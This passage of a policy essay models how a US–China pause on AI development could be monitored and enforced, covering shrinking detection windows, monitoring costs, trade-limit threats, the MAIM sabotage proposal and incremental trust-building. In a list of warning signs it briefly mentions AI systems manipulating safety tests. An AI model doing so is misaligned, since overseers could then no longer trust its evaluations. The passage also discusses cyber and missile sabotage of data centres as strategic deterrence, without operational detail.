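The United States could tolerate this partly because it had a response ready. Under the later New START treaty, it could load many more warheads onto missiles and bombers it already had, according to a State Department report quoted by The Washington Times (2010). A state that has paused its AI programme would instead have to restart it, perhaps with only a few months before the cheating state overtook it.

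The time available to detect cheating can also shrink while everyone complies. President Obama said in a 2015 interview that the nuclear deal with Iran would lengthen the time Iran needed to enrich uranium for a bomb from two or three months to at least a year. But he added that by years 13 to 15, Iran would have more advanced centrifuges, and the time would fall "almost down to zero" (BTPM, 2015). The economist Li Gan argues in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) that a pause in AI development has a similar weakness, because both countries keep accumulating chips while they wait.

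### Why a six-month lead can last a year

The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States leads China in AI by four to eight months, but that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. The second figure is larger because China makes much of its progress by training on the outputs of American models and using algorithms discovered in the United States. During a halt, the United States would make no new discoveries, so China would gradually run out of things to copy.

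Suppose the follower is 30 units of capability behind. Its own research adds 1 unit a month, and copying closes 13.3 per cent of the remaining gap each month, which is 4 units at first. It therefore advances by 5 units a month and is six months behind a leader moving at the same speed. If the leader halts, the follower closes half the gap in just under four months. By then copying adds only 2 units a month, and the second half takes more than eight months. In general, if G is the gap, a the speed of the follower's own research and δ the fraction of the gap that copying closes each month, the catch-up time is

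(1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a)

With the figures above, this is 12 months.

Gan's main model also lets research speed up as AI improves. Gan chose its inputs to reproduce a six-month lead and a 12-month catch-up time. With those inputs, the follower initially gets 81 per cent of its progress from copying. Nobody has measured this share, and the estimate depends heavily on the size of the lead. In the simpler version with constant research speed, a 12-month catch-up time implies a share of 94 per cent if the lead is four months and 58 per cent if it is eight.

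### Why the time shrinks during a pause

Gan assumes that the amount of compute in each country doubles every six months, even during the pause, and that quadrupling compute doubles the speed of research. A follower that starts cheating after one year of compliance can therefore do its own research twice as fast as at the start of the pause, and one that starts after two years can do it four times as fast. Copying does not speed up, because the gap is the same as before. In the simple example, raising the follower's own research from 1 unit a month to 2 cuts the catch-up time from 12 months to about 8.2, and raising it to 4 cuts the time to about 5.2. In the full model, the catch-up time falls to 8.61 months after one year and 5.74 after two.

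An observer comparing the two countries' best models would see no change during those two years. A detection rule written at the start could become useless without anyone noticing. If monitors are sure to find a secret programme within ten months, and the cheating begins when the pause does, the leader can restart before the follower overtakes it. If the cheating begins after a year of compliance, the same monitors would report it more than a month after the follower had overtaken the leader.

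The response window is the catch-up time minus the time the leader needs to restart. In the main example, Gan assumes the leader can restart at once, so the window equals the catch-up time.

### How much monitoring an agreement needs

Each state gets C if both comply, T if it breaks out and the other does not respond in time, R if both race, and S if it waits while the other races. (C is the "reward" for mutual restraint in the earlier notation, and R here means the race.) Gan assumes that T > C > R > S, so without monitoring the game is a prisoner's dilemma.

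Gan assigns survival a value of 1 and strategic control a value of 4. The two states share control equally unless one breaks out alone. The chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent if neither races, 20 per cent if one does and 40 per cent if both do. Racing subtracts 0.8 from a state's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. Mutual compliance is therefore worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2, or 2.5, to each state. By the same method, a successful breakout is worth 3.2, racing when both race is worth 1.0, and waiting while the other races is worth 0.6.

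Monitors find a secret programme at random, at an average rate of m findings a month. If the response window is w months, the chance that they find nothing in time is e^(−mw). A cheat whom they catch in time ends up in a race and gets R, while one whom they miss gets T. Complying is at least as good as cheating if

C ≥ e^(−mw) × T + (1 − e^(−mw)) × R

which rearranges to

m ≥ ln((T − R)/(C − R)) / w

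The shorter the window, the more monitoring the states need. But they will only pay for monitoring if they still do better than in a race. At a cost of 27 per unit for each state, this means that

27m ≤ C − R

With the payoffs above, the logarithm is ln(2.2/1.5), or 0.383. For a 12-month window, the states need 0.383/12, or 0.0319, findings a month. They are willing to pay for up to 1.5/27, or 0.0556, a month. The required rate reaches that maximum when the window is 0.383/0.0556, or 6.89 months. Gan calls this the critical window, and the follower's catch-up time falls below it after 18.9 months.

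| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Findings needed per month | Payoff after paying for monitoring | Better than a race (1.0)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.64 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.49 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.30 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.04 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.70 | No |

By month 24, monitors could still deter cheating, but each state would rather race than pay for them. In this model, Aschenbrenner's claim that breakout would be too easy means that the window is shorter than the critical window. On these figures, the five-year pause in Plan A would fail unless its terms slowed the decline or made monitoring cheaper.

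### Why a 32 per cent chance of detection can deter

The monitoring in the first row is weak. It would take 31 months on average to find a secret programme and has only a 32 per cent chance of finding one within the 12-month window. It still deters cheating because a cheat has more to lose than to gain. A successful breakout raises the cheat's payoff from 2.5 to 3.2, a gain of 0.7, while getting caught lowers it to 1.0, a loss of 1.5. A 68 per cent chance of gaining 0.7 roughly offsets a 32 per cent chance of losing 1.5.

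The only punishment here is a return to the race that would have happened without an agreement. Fred Iklé, who later ran the US arms control agency, doubted in 1961 that restoring the previous military balance would deter anyone. Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, quotes him describing the cheat's reasoning as "heads you lose, tails we're even". That overlooks the value the cheat loses when the agreement ends, but Iklé is close to right when that value is small. If C were 1.2 instead of 2.5, monitors would have to catch 91 per cent of breakouts in time.

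A defence minister might still find a 32 per cent chance of detection unacceptable. It is enough to make a rational rival comply, but if the rival cheats anyway, perhaps because its leaders misjudge the odds, the breakout succeeds 68 per cent of the time. The START standard required confidence that the United States could detect a serious violation in time. To catch 90 per cent of breakouts within 12 months, the two states would need 0.19 findings a month. At 27 per unit, that would cost each of them 5.2, more than three times what the agreement is worth to them. They could afford this standard, even on the first day, only if monitoring cost less than 8 per unit.

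### What changes the date

The month in which the agreement stops being worthwhile depends strongly on Gan's inputs. Each row below changes one thing from the main example.

| Change | Last month in which an agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Cannot start |
| Leader needs one month to restart | 14.8 |
| Leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
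| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Follower gets 61 per cent of its initial progress from copying | 8.0 |
| Follower gets 41 per cent of its initial progress from copying | 2.5 |
| Follower has as much compute as the leader but is six months behind | Cannot start |
| Leader would win 55 per cent of control in a race | 10.8 |
| Leader would win 45 per cent of control in a race | 25.7 |
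| Both states do the same safety research | 25.5 |

With monitoring at half the cost, the date is month 31.8 only because the planned pause lasts 36 months. A state that started cheating after month 31.8 could not catch up before the leader restarted on schedule.

A one-month delay shortens the agreement by about four months, and governments have taken far longer than a month to respond to violations. According to the Foreign Service Journal (2020), inspections under the INF Treaty ended in 2001, the United States became aware of a problem with Russian compliance after 2010, and it withdrew in August 2019. If a state had destroyed its best model and needed six months to train a replacement, while its rival had secretly kept a model, the catch-up time would have to be at least 12.89 months, and no agreement could start.

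The rows about closer rivals matter most for the United States and China. The follower in the main example is weak on its own: its independent research is only as productive as the leader's would be with 1.7 per cent of the leader's compute. A follower that relied less on copying would slow down less once the leader halted. With the leader's compute and a six-month lag, it would catch up in 4.4 months, and the states would need about 2.7 times as much monitoring to deter it. Halving the cost of monitoring would reduce the critical window to 3.45 months, so an agreement could at least begin. If AI is now speeding up research as much as METR estimates it has at Anthropic, a cheating follower could also do more of its own research than the model assumes.

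If two states have equal capability, any secret progress immediately puts the cheat ahead. The time left to respond then depends on how large a lead would be decisive. In Gan's calculations, an agreement between equals cannot start if six months of full-speed progress would be decisive. It lasts until month 12.4 if a decisive lead takes 12 months of such progress, and until month 22.8 if it takes 18. When the states are unequal, the leader can cheat too. The main example gives the follower a constant 12 months to respond, but if this window also shrinks as compute grows, the agreement may end in month 12.4.

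When stakes are unequal, the weaker state is more tempted to cheat because it has less to lose from a race. If a race would give the leader 55 per cent of strategic control and the follower 45 per cent, the follower would also have only 45 per cent under the agreement, while a successful breakout would still give it everything. Giving the follower a somewhat larger share under the agreement reduces this temptation, which suggests that concessions to the weaker state could prolong an agreement.

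Matched safety research makes the agreement more valuable. In the main model, the follower learns about safety at half the leader's rate. If the agreement commits both states to the same safety programme, the simulated chance of catastrophe over a 36-month pause falls by about a third, from 2.3 to 1.6 per cent. Gan applies the same proportional cut to the 10 per cent risk assumed in the game, which raises C to 2.6 and shortens the critical window to 5.44 months. The follower catches up no more slowly than before, but the states are willing to pay for more monitoring. The benefit disappears if checking the safety programme raises the cost of monitoring by more than 27 per cent.

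States could also stop adding chips. The window shrinks in this model only because compute keeps growing, so if both states froze their stocks, the time needed to close a given capability gap would stay the same. Hidden chips and better algorithms could still shorten that time. A freeze would be costly to both economies, whereas Gan's pause lets companies use their growing supply of chips to serve customers.

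### When the leader would rather not restart

The analysis so far assumes that the honest state would respond to a breach. The Congressional Research Service reports that many American analysts in the 1970s and 1980s expected the United States to do nothing about Soviet violations even if it detected them, because it lacked either the military capability or the political will. In an AI agreement, the honest state might have a better reason not to respond.

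Restarting is credible if R is greater than S. A state that restarts can recover its share of strategic control, but it must bear the cost of developing AI again and adds to the risk of catastrophe. In the main example, the recovered control is worth 1.2 after allowing for the risk and the cost is 0.8, so the threat is credible. That example assumes a 40 per cent chance of catastrophe when both states race. Gan simulates the race itself using the AI Futures Project's illustrative scenario, in which developing AI at full speed is much more dangerous and a race between the two countries has an 80 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe.

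If the figure in the game is changed to 80 per cent and the others stay the same, racing is worth −0.2 to the leader and waiting 0.6. The leader would therefore stay paused even after seeing its rival cheat, much like the leader in the model by Roussel and colleagues. Better monitoring would not help, because the follower has nothing to fear from being caught.

Gan finds that, with the simulated risks, safety research during the pause makes a race survivable enough for the threat to restart to be credible after 6.1 months. An agreement can then hold until month 10.4, but something other than that threat would have to keep the follower from cheating before month 6.1. If full-speed development by one country has a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe instead of 75 per cent, the threat is credible from the first day. But the states then gain so little from avoiding a race that they would stop paying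 for monitoring after 0.1 months, or after 5.3 months if monitoring cost half as much.

### Domestic limits while a rival races

Without an agreement, a government might limit its own companies and hope its rival follows. The AI Futures Project has proposed several such limits. Under a risk ceiling, outside assessors would estimate the danger each company creates, and the government would cap it. Another rule would let companies automate their research only with older models, perhaps at least nine months old.

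Both rules make the leader's own AI safer in Gan's simulation, yet they make the world more dangerous if the follower keeps racing.

| What the leader does | Chance that the leader's AI causes a catastrophe, ignoring the follower | Chance of a catastrophe from either country |
|---|---|---|
| Races at full speed | 75% | 80% |
| Obeys a monthly risk ceiling | 65% | 97% |
| Uses only older models for research | 68% | 87% |

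Both rules slow the leader most at the end, when its systems are already very capable. The follower, which learns about safety half as fast, then has time to catch up, and both countries run very dangerous programmes at the same time. Spreading the delay more evenly lowers the risk. If the leader devotes 5 per cent of its compute to making AI more capable and 25 per cent to safety throughout, the chance of a catastrophe from either country falls to 41 per cent. A 12-month pause with continued safety research reduces it to 29 per cent, although the follower has caught up by the end.

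This conflicts with the AI Futures Project's view that slowing down is most valuable late, because the risks are greatest then and more capable AI can help with safety research. But the project also says the United States could relax its ceiling if China accelerated, and the simulation doesn't include that option.

The result also depends on an assumption about how the race ends. In the table, the danger from both countries ends as soon as one of them develops AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, perhaps because the winner can then stop the other's programme. If each country instead remains dangerous until it reaches that level itself, the chance of catastrophe is about 99 per cent in a full-speed race, 99 per cent with the ceiling and 97 per cent with older models. The two rules then do not raise the risk, but they reduce it very little. If both countries pause for 24 months,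 the chance of catastrophe is 7 per cent if the danger ends when the first country reaches that level, and 79 per cent if it does not.

### How much weight the dates can bear

Gan describes the payoffs as illustrative and says there is no evidence to guide the values of survival and strategic control. Small changes to the payoffs greatly change the results. If a successful breakout were worth 4 instead of 3.2, the critical window would be 12.5 months and no agreement could start. If it were worth 2.8, the window would be 3.3 months and the agreement could last for almost the whole pause. The 18.9-month figure therefore does not indicate how long a real treaty would last. The claim that the window shrinks is much more robust, since it requires only a fixed gap and a follower whose own research gets faster.

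The model also treats a follower as having won the strategic contest once it passes the paused leader, which is open to question. In Gan's simulation, if the follower cheats from the start and the leader waits all 36 months, the leader still reaches the final level of capability first, in month 39.6. This is because the follower has nobody left to copy once it is ahead, and its own research is slow. Overtaking is decisive only if the follower can use a temporary lead to do lasting damage, for example by disabling the leader's data centres.

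The model includes only the financial cost of monitoring. Coe and Vaynman's work on arms control suggests that governments worry more about what inspectors might learn. Suppose that admitting inspectors exposes secrets worth 0.3 to each state, whatever happens afterwards. The most that the states will spend on monitoring falls from 1.5 to 1.2, the critical window rises to about 8.6 months, and the agreement ends around month 12. A loss of more than about 0.64 would prevent the agreement from starting. More intrusive monitoring would probably expose more secrets, so the loss could grow as the window shrinks and the states have to monitor more closely.

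The model leaves out false alarms and assumes that both states see and believe every finding. It also leaves out repeated renewals, which could make cooperation easier.

The minimum level of monitoring is also enough only for a state that is certain its rival will comply. With a 32 per cent chance of detection, complying and cheating are equally good if the rival complies, so any doubt makes cheating better. If monitors would catch 40 per cent of breakouts in time, a state should comply when it thinks its rival is at least 57 per cent likely to do so. By month 18.9 the states can achieve only the minimum level of monitoring, so any real agreement would break down earlier unless the two governments trusted each other completely.

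### If both states prefer restraint

Many of the models in earlier sections suggest that a sufficiently dangerous race is an assurance game, in which C is greater than T. The logarithm in the monitoring condition is then zero or negative, or, if T is no greater than R, a breakout cannot benefit a state. A state that expects its rival to comply would not cheat even if it were certain not to be caught, so no monitoring is needed to deter it.

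But monitoring can still reassure. In the second payoff table near the beginning (6 for mutual restraint, 4 for racing alone, 2 for a mutual race and 0 for holding back alone), a state had to think its rival more than 50 per cent likely to hold back. Now suppose that monitors have a chance D of detecting a breakout in time for the honest state to restart, so that both then get 2. If q is the chance that the rival complies, complying is worth 6q + 2D(1 − q), and cheating is worth (4 − 2D)q + 2(1 − q). Complying is better when

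q > (1 − D)/2

If the detection rate is 32 per cent, as in Gan's example, an honest state can risk stopping first when it believes there is at least a 34 per cent chance that its rival will comply. If the rate is 90 per cent, a 5 per cent chance is enough, because the state will probably find out in time if its rival cheats.

The shrinking window matters less in this game. If monitors keep finding secret programmes at the same monthly rate while the window shrinks from 12 months to 5.74, their chance of detecting one in time drops from 32 to 17 per cent. The trust each state needs then rises from 34 to 42 per cent, but it can never exceed 50 per cent, the level needed with no monitoring.

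If only one of the two states prefers restraint, however, Gan's condition still has to hold for the other. The restrained state would then have to help pay for deterring its rival and accept the same inspections, even though it would never cheat.

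## What penalties and inducements could keep both states in an agreement

A state that cheats may have little to fear if the honest state's only response is to restart development, so states could add other consequences. In the first payoff table, a state got 7 for racing alone and 6 for mutual restraint. A penalty of 1.5 for cheating, or a reward of 1.5 reserved for complying states, would make restraint the better choice against a restrained rival. Either one turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, though a mutual race remains an equilibrium.

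Those figures hold only if cheating is certain to be punished once detected. If monitors have a 32 per cent chance of catching a cheat, and the other state has a 50 per cent chance of acting on the evidence, the penalty has to exceed 6.25. If the other state were certain to act, half that penalty would be enough. The table gives rough judgements of the main options.

| Penalty | Who acts | Cost to the cheat | Cost to the punisher | How soon it works | Would the punisher still want to use it? |
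|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ending access to rented chips | United States | Slower research and releases | Lost rental income | Days or weeks | Probably, since it also slows a competitor |
| Stopping chip exports | United States and its allies | Slower growth, though existing chips keep working | Lost sales, and a stronger Chinese chip industry | Months or years | Often, but chip companies would object |
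| Broad trade limits | Either state | Large losses across the economy | Large losses too | Weeks or months | Doubtful |
| Withholding shared benefits | Whoever supplies them | Loss of money or services | Little or nothing | At once | Usually |
| Cyber sabotage | Either state | Weeks or months of delay | Reprisals, and loss of secret access | Days, if prepared in advance | Possibly |
| Missile strikes | Either state | Loss of data centres | Risk of nuclear war | Hours | Only if it thought its survival was at stake |

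### Threatening to limit trade

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that China will not accept a slowdown that puts it permanently in second place. They conclude that the United States must be prepared to threaten to throttle trade to encourage a mutual deal.

The claim about second place is plausible, as Moscow rejected the 1964 freeze on missiles and bombers partly because it would have locked in an American lead. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes experts who think both sides of the American debate about slowing down want to contain China. Those experts could cite the title of a September commentary from AEI, a Washington think tank, *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China*, which calls for reciprocal Chinese restraint. But a state might refuse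 to be second permanently and still accept a three-year gap. The claim therefore supports offering China a way to catch up at least as well as it supports threatening China.

Whether the threat of trade limits would work depends on what China expects after it signs. Suppose China expects a payoff of 5 from a race and 4 from a deal that leaves it behind, and that trade limits would reduce either payoff by k. China gains from the deal only if signing lowers the chance of limits by more than 1/k, which is 50 percentage points if k is 2 and 25 if k is 4. If China is certain to face limits without a deal but sees a 60 per cent chance of facing them even after signing, then signing lowers the chance by 40 points. That is enough if k is 4, but not if k is 2. Washington has to convince Beijing both that it would impose the limits without a deal and that it would not impose them if China complied.

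Chinese companies had been avoiding the ban on importing advanced American chips by renting them in data centres abroad. Under an American rule of November 2026, suppliers now need a licence for chips going into a data centre that serves Chinese companies above a threshold of computing power equivalent to roughly 760 H100s, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Data centres that already exceeded the threshold have 90 days from 19 November to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for many chip shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because buyers there might pass the chips on.

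Losing foreign computing power could hurt Chinese developers fairly quickly. If it doubled the time between a company's major releases from six months to a year, for example, the delay would matter within the response windows in Gan's model. A ban on new chip exports would take longer to have an effect, because a state that cheated could use the chips it already had.

However, the rule is a poor example of a conditional threat. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions. The announcement contains no offer to relax restrictions if China slows its AI development. Because the rule applies whatever China does, it gives China no reason to hold back, though it may limit how fast China can race. Washington could turn the rule into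 a bargaining tool by tying licences to compliance with a pause. Bessent would be well placed to propose this, since he leads the American side of the AI dialogue and his department helped to write the rule.

### How long the leverage would last

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December, estimates how much computing power American and Chinese companies would have under different American policies. If the United States let Chinese companies rent chips through large American providers, American companies would have five times as much computing power as Chinese ones in 2030, or three times as much if China greatly expanded its own chip production. Strict enforcement would raise the American lead from five to 17 times, or from three to five times if China expanded production. American policy therefore makes less difference if China succeeds in making more of its own chips.

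China has strong reasons to make its own chips succeed. Its drive for a domestic supply chain began long before the American limits on AI chips, and its government has signalled that it will make customers keep using Huawei's chips (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Each new American threat makes that policy look wiser in Beijing. Schiffer (2026), in *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory*, argues that export controls can no longer determine who leads in AI. They could still support an agreement if a state that cheated expected to lose more from them than it gained by cheating, though that becomes harder to achieve as China's own chips improve.

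American willingness to use the threat has also varied. In August 2025 the Trump administration let Nvidia and AMD resume selling some AI chips to China in return for 15 per cent of the revenue, and in December it approved sales of Nvidia's more capable H200, according to Bauerle Danzman's *A Strategy of Extraction* (2026). In January the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review. Ten months later, the administration tightened the rules on rented chips. The National Interest's *Washington’s Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China’s Growing Strength* (2025) attributes the earlier loosening to fear of trade disruption. Rhodium Group expects policy to remain muddled, partly because Washington worries about Chinese retaliation.

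A wider trade threat would hurt China more but be less believable. McFaul (2026), in *How To Manage Tech Competition with China*, estimates that a sharp break with the Chinese economy would cost the United States more than $1 trillion in sales over ten years. A president might accept that loss after discovering a large secret training run, but probably not after an ambiguous finding about a few missing chips.

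### How China could trust that the limits would end

Many American officials favour chip controls even without an agreement, because the controls help preserve the American lead. This makes a US threat to impose controls easy to believe, but it also makes it hard to believe that the United States would drop them if China complied. China might halt its AI programme, lose time and then face the same controls under a new justification, such as human rights or Taiwan.

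Washington could reduce this risk by lifting the limits in stages as inspectors confirmed each Chinese step. Chips China had already received would keep some of their value if the deal collapsed, but they would also help China race afterwards. Congress could write an end date for the limits into law, so that a president would need new legislation to renew them. That would be more reassuring than a presidential promise, but a later Congress could still reverse it.

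China can also threaten to retaliate. After Trump and Xi reached a trade truce in October 2025, China suspended new export controls on rare earths, minerals that many high-technology products need. The United States suspended a rule that extended its export restrictions to companies majority-owned by those on its blacklists. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) set that suspension to end on 9 November 2026 unless the government extended it. Each side could reimpose what it had suspended, so neither had to rely entirely on the other's goodwill. A short suspension would be less suitable for a halt of several years, since each renewal would let both governments demand more.

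### Threatening to sabotage a rival's project

Trade limits slow down a state that breaks the agreement, but sabotage might stop it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). A state that tried to dominate others through AI would expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeded. Those rivals might use cyberattacks to degrade a training run or, in the extreme case, bomb the data centres.

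The name Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) resembles mutual assured destruction, in which a state that launches nuclear weapons can expect nuclear retaliation. MAIM relies on prevention rather than retaliation, so the attacker does not have to survive a first strike, and the threat can deter even if nobody could prove who carried out the attack.

The proposal assumes that a state with the only superintelligence could dominate everyone else, that its rivals would not trust a promise to refrain, and that they would also be in danger if it lost control of the system. It also assumes that rivals could act on these fears, because leading AI projects depend on large, expensive data centres that are hard to hide or protect. Hendrycks and colleagues believe that MAIM already describes the position of the leading AI powers. To make it more stable, they recommend agreed escalation ladders, data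 centres far from cities, and some transparency about how those data centres are used.

Oscar Delaney of IAPS breaks the claim into three parts, assuming the United States is ahead. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, a 60 per cent chance that China would then delay American development by at least six months through sabotage, and a 60 per cent chance that the United States would then back down. Together these give about a 25 per cent chance that MAIM would work as described. Even if each part had an 80 per cent chance, the combined chance would be only 51 per cent.

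### What critics say about visibility, limits and escalation

Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND warn that a state might attack too early because of poor intelligence about its rival. Jason Ross Arnold adds that AI capabilities could jump before anyone outside noticed. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). That is largely true, but governments that had planned sabotage and come to see it as legitimate might act on a false alarm sooner. Better transparency would reduce false alarms but also give a rival a more accurate list of targets, the problem Coe and Vaynman found in arms inspections.

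Critics also object that nobody has defined what would justify an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest fully autonomous AI research as the threshold, with many AI systems designing their successors without people. Delaney points out that a state could approach that threshold gradually, with no single step that seemed worth a war. David Abecassis thinks the final stage might take only days or weeks, too little time for a rival to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections allow months or years, and that states could use earlier thresholds if necessary.

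They also argue that deterrence can work without a precise limit. American generals have suggested they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be. But an attack on a power grid is plainly hostile, while companies already use AI in their research every day. A rival would have to decide how much automated research was too much, and the other state might not know it had gone too far.

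Escalation is the most serious difficulty. The same data centres may serve companies and armed forces, so a limited attack could look like the start of a wider war. In the second payoff table, an honest state whose rival has cheated gets 0 if it waits and 2 if it races. Suppose sabotage would restore mutual restraint, worth 6, unless it led to a war, worth −50. Sabotage is better than racing only if the risk of war is below about 7 per cent. A covert cyberattack might meet that condition, but a missile strike on American or Chinese soil probably would not.

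Rehman and colleagues also question whether a credible threat would deter anyone, because a state that stops its project loses roughly what it would lose if its rival sabotaged it. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful without preventing superintelligence altogether. They argue that a determined state would have to spend money protecting its data centres, which would slow it down, and that ignoring repeated warnings would reveal its intentions.

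The objection from Rehman and colleagues is weaker under a mutual agreement, because a state that stops voluntarily also gets its rival to stop, while a state that cheats and suffers sabotage may face a rival that is free to continue. If the honest state thinks a renewed race would be too dangerous to join, it could also use sabotage to disable the cheater's secret project without restarting its own.

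Hendrycks and Khoja accept that minimal forms of MAIM need no treaty. They present its threats of sabotage as a path towards verification and enforceable agreements, since states would otherwise have little reason to open their data centres. This is plausible if both states feel vulnerable. But the threats cannot replace an agreement for long, because they do not establish what each state may do or give an accused state a way to clear itself. They also work badly against a hidden project, because a rival must find the project before sabotaging it.

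MAIM could make verification harder. Hendrycks and Khoja discourage states from protecting their AI projects in ways that rivals might see as a drastic escalation. But a reliable shutdown needs very strong security around stored models. The two states would have to agree on protection that kept out thieves without making a project immune to attack.

### Voluntary promises with punishment for cheats

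States could punish only the projects that had promised to hold back, rather than threatening every fast-moving one. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues study this idea with an evolutionary model in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021). Pairs of developers, drawn from a population of 100, race each other for a large prize. Safe developers pay a cost and move at speed 1, while unsafe ones pay nothing and, in the main example, move at speed 1.5. An unsafe winner may suffer a disaster and lose its gains. Developers tend to copy the strategies that earn the most.

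With those speeds, unsafe development is better for the group when the risk of disaster is below 33 per cent. Above 78 per cent, developers choose safety without any punishment. Between those levels, the group would do better if everyone developed safely, but individual developers tend not to.

In a model of a race between two AI developers, each can promise beforehand to develop safely. The promise applies only if both make it, and a developer that refuses can be unsafe without punishment. If one breaks the promise, the other can slow it down, but doing so also slows the punisher. When punishment is efficient, the cheat's speed falls from 1.5 to 0.5 and the punisher's from 1 to 0.7, which leaves the honest developer ahead in speed. When punishment is inefficient, the cheat's speed still falls to 0.5, but the punisher stops completely.

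Han and colleagues find that voluntary promises backed by efficient punishment make safe behaviour much more common when the risk is intermediate. Such promises also leave developers free to move fast when the risk is low, whereas punishing all unsafe behaviour would discourage useful innovation. If punishment is inefficient, some developers survive by making promises and then breaking them. The results are similar when an outside institution punishes violators.

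The United States and China differ from this population because there are only two of them, so cheating cannot die out as states copy more successful neighbours. If one cheats, its only peer is the victim, which may be unable to bear the burden of punishing it. Han and colleagues mention the European Union and the United Nations as possible institutions, but neither could force a superpower to slow down. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues has the same limitation, because its Executive Council would begin with the United States and China as members. If either cheated, the other would have to lead the response.

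The model also assumes that a disaster harms only the developer that took the risk. A state that refused to make any commitment would therefore pose no danger to others in the model, but a real loss of control could harm everyone. The model supports choosing punishments that do little harm to the state imposing them, but it gives little reason to think a great power could safely ignore a rival that refused to sign.

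### Sharing the benefits

Rewards can be easier to withdraw than punishments are to impose, because withdrawing a reward saves the state money. Rewards can also reduce the temptation to race. In the example from Abraham and colleagues with payoffs of 10 and 2 and a shared cost of 1, a country gains 0.6 by accelerating alone. If the winner had to give the loser more than 1.5, that gain would disappear and the game would become an assurance game.

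Han and colleagues discuss the Windfall Clause, a similar proposal for sharing very large AI profits, and note that it would need substantial legal mechanisms. If rival states made such a deal, the state that won the race might also be strong enough to refuse to pay. Sharing benefits throughout the agreement would be safer, because each state could still respond if the other broke its promise.

Scher and Thiergart describe a scenario in which an American company has automated almost all remote work and the United States has about 80 per cent of the world's AI chips. China threatens war unless development slows, and the two countries agree that China will mainly monitor the United States. In return, China might receive the previous generation of American models or a share of American economic growth. That would partly answer Salib's point about second place, because China would share in the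 gains even while behind.

If the United States gave China a model's weights as a reward for compliance, it could not take them back after a breach, and Chinese engineers could learn from them. If it provided the same model as an online service, it could cut off access in minutes. But China would depend on a rival's computers and would probably want its own means of retaliating if the United States cut it off unfairly. Regular payments would reveal less technology and be easy to stop, but American voters might object to sending money to China.

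### Agreed warning signs and planned restarts

States could also promise now to halt later, if clear signs of danger appeared. Wagman suggests agreeing on warning signs, such as AI systems doing much more AI research on their own, better attempts to manipulate safety tests, sharp gains in dangerous biological or cyber abilities, or unusual growth in computing power. When a sign appeared, specified kinds of development would slow or stop before the dangerous capability arrived. The Center for American Progress wants the two governments to define a "genuine security threat" that would require them to slow down, and to set up an "AI red phone" for urgent warnings.

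An agreement to stop when a warning sign appears should be easier to accept than an immediate halt, since neither state gives up anything until the danger is visible. But the sign may appear just when continuing has become most valuable, and the state that sees it first may conceal it. Independent evaluators could make concealment harder if they reported directly to both governments.

The negotiators would also have to decide whether one state or both must stop when an AI system shows a warning sign. The leading state's system will probably show one first. If only the leader has to stop, the follower can catch up and even overtake it before its own system shows the same sign. If both have to stop, the follower stays in second place. A compromise might let the follower continue under inspection until it reached the leader's level, then hold both there. The leader would be giving up its advantage,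 which it might accept only if it was very worried about its own system.

A planned restart could make second place more tolerable because the halt would not be permanent. It would also give companies a reason to keep their engineers. But a known end date weakens the threat of future retaliation, as the repeated games showed, and both states would use the final months to prepare for a race. They could instead restart gradually, with each increase in capability depending on successful inspections. The limits would then not all disappear on a single day, although a disagreement over any inspection could delay the whole schedule.

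### Starting with small steps

A state that doubts its rival can begin with a small concession and make a larger one only after the rival responds. Suppose a state would lose 10 units by halting fully if its rival cheated. If the two states divide the halt into ten equal steps, and each waits for the other to complete a step before taking the next, the honest state loses only about 1 unit if its rival cheats at any one step.

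Small steps are a weaker test of intentions than large ones because a dishonest state has little to gain by cheating so early. Suppose a state thinks its rival is 60 per cent likely to be honest, and that an honest rival would always comply. If a dishonest rival would complete a small step 90 per cent of the time, seeing the rival comply raises the estimate only to 62.5 per cent. If a dishonest rival would complete a much larger step only 20 per cent of the time, compliance raises the estimate to about 88 per cent.

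In June 1963, President Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. The promise risked little, since the country had finished a large series of atmospheric tests the previous November and could resume testing if the Soviet Union did. It was therefore weak evidence that the United States would accept a limit that required giving up more, but it helped improve relations before the test ban treaty that summer.

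A patient rival may complete nine small steps so that it can cheat on the tenth, when the honest state has relaxed or given up its means of responding. The steps should therefore require larger concessions as trust grows, so that a dishonest state is tempted to reveal itself before the end. For AI, the two governments might first exchange safety tests, then open a few data centres to inspectors, then each stop one large training run. Deleting a model, the hardest step to reverse, should come last.
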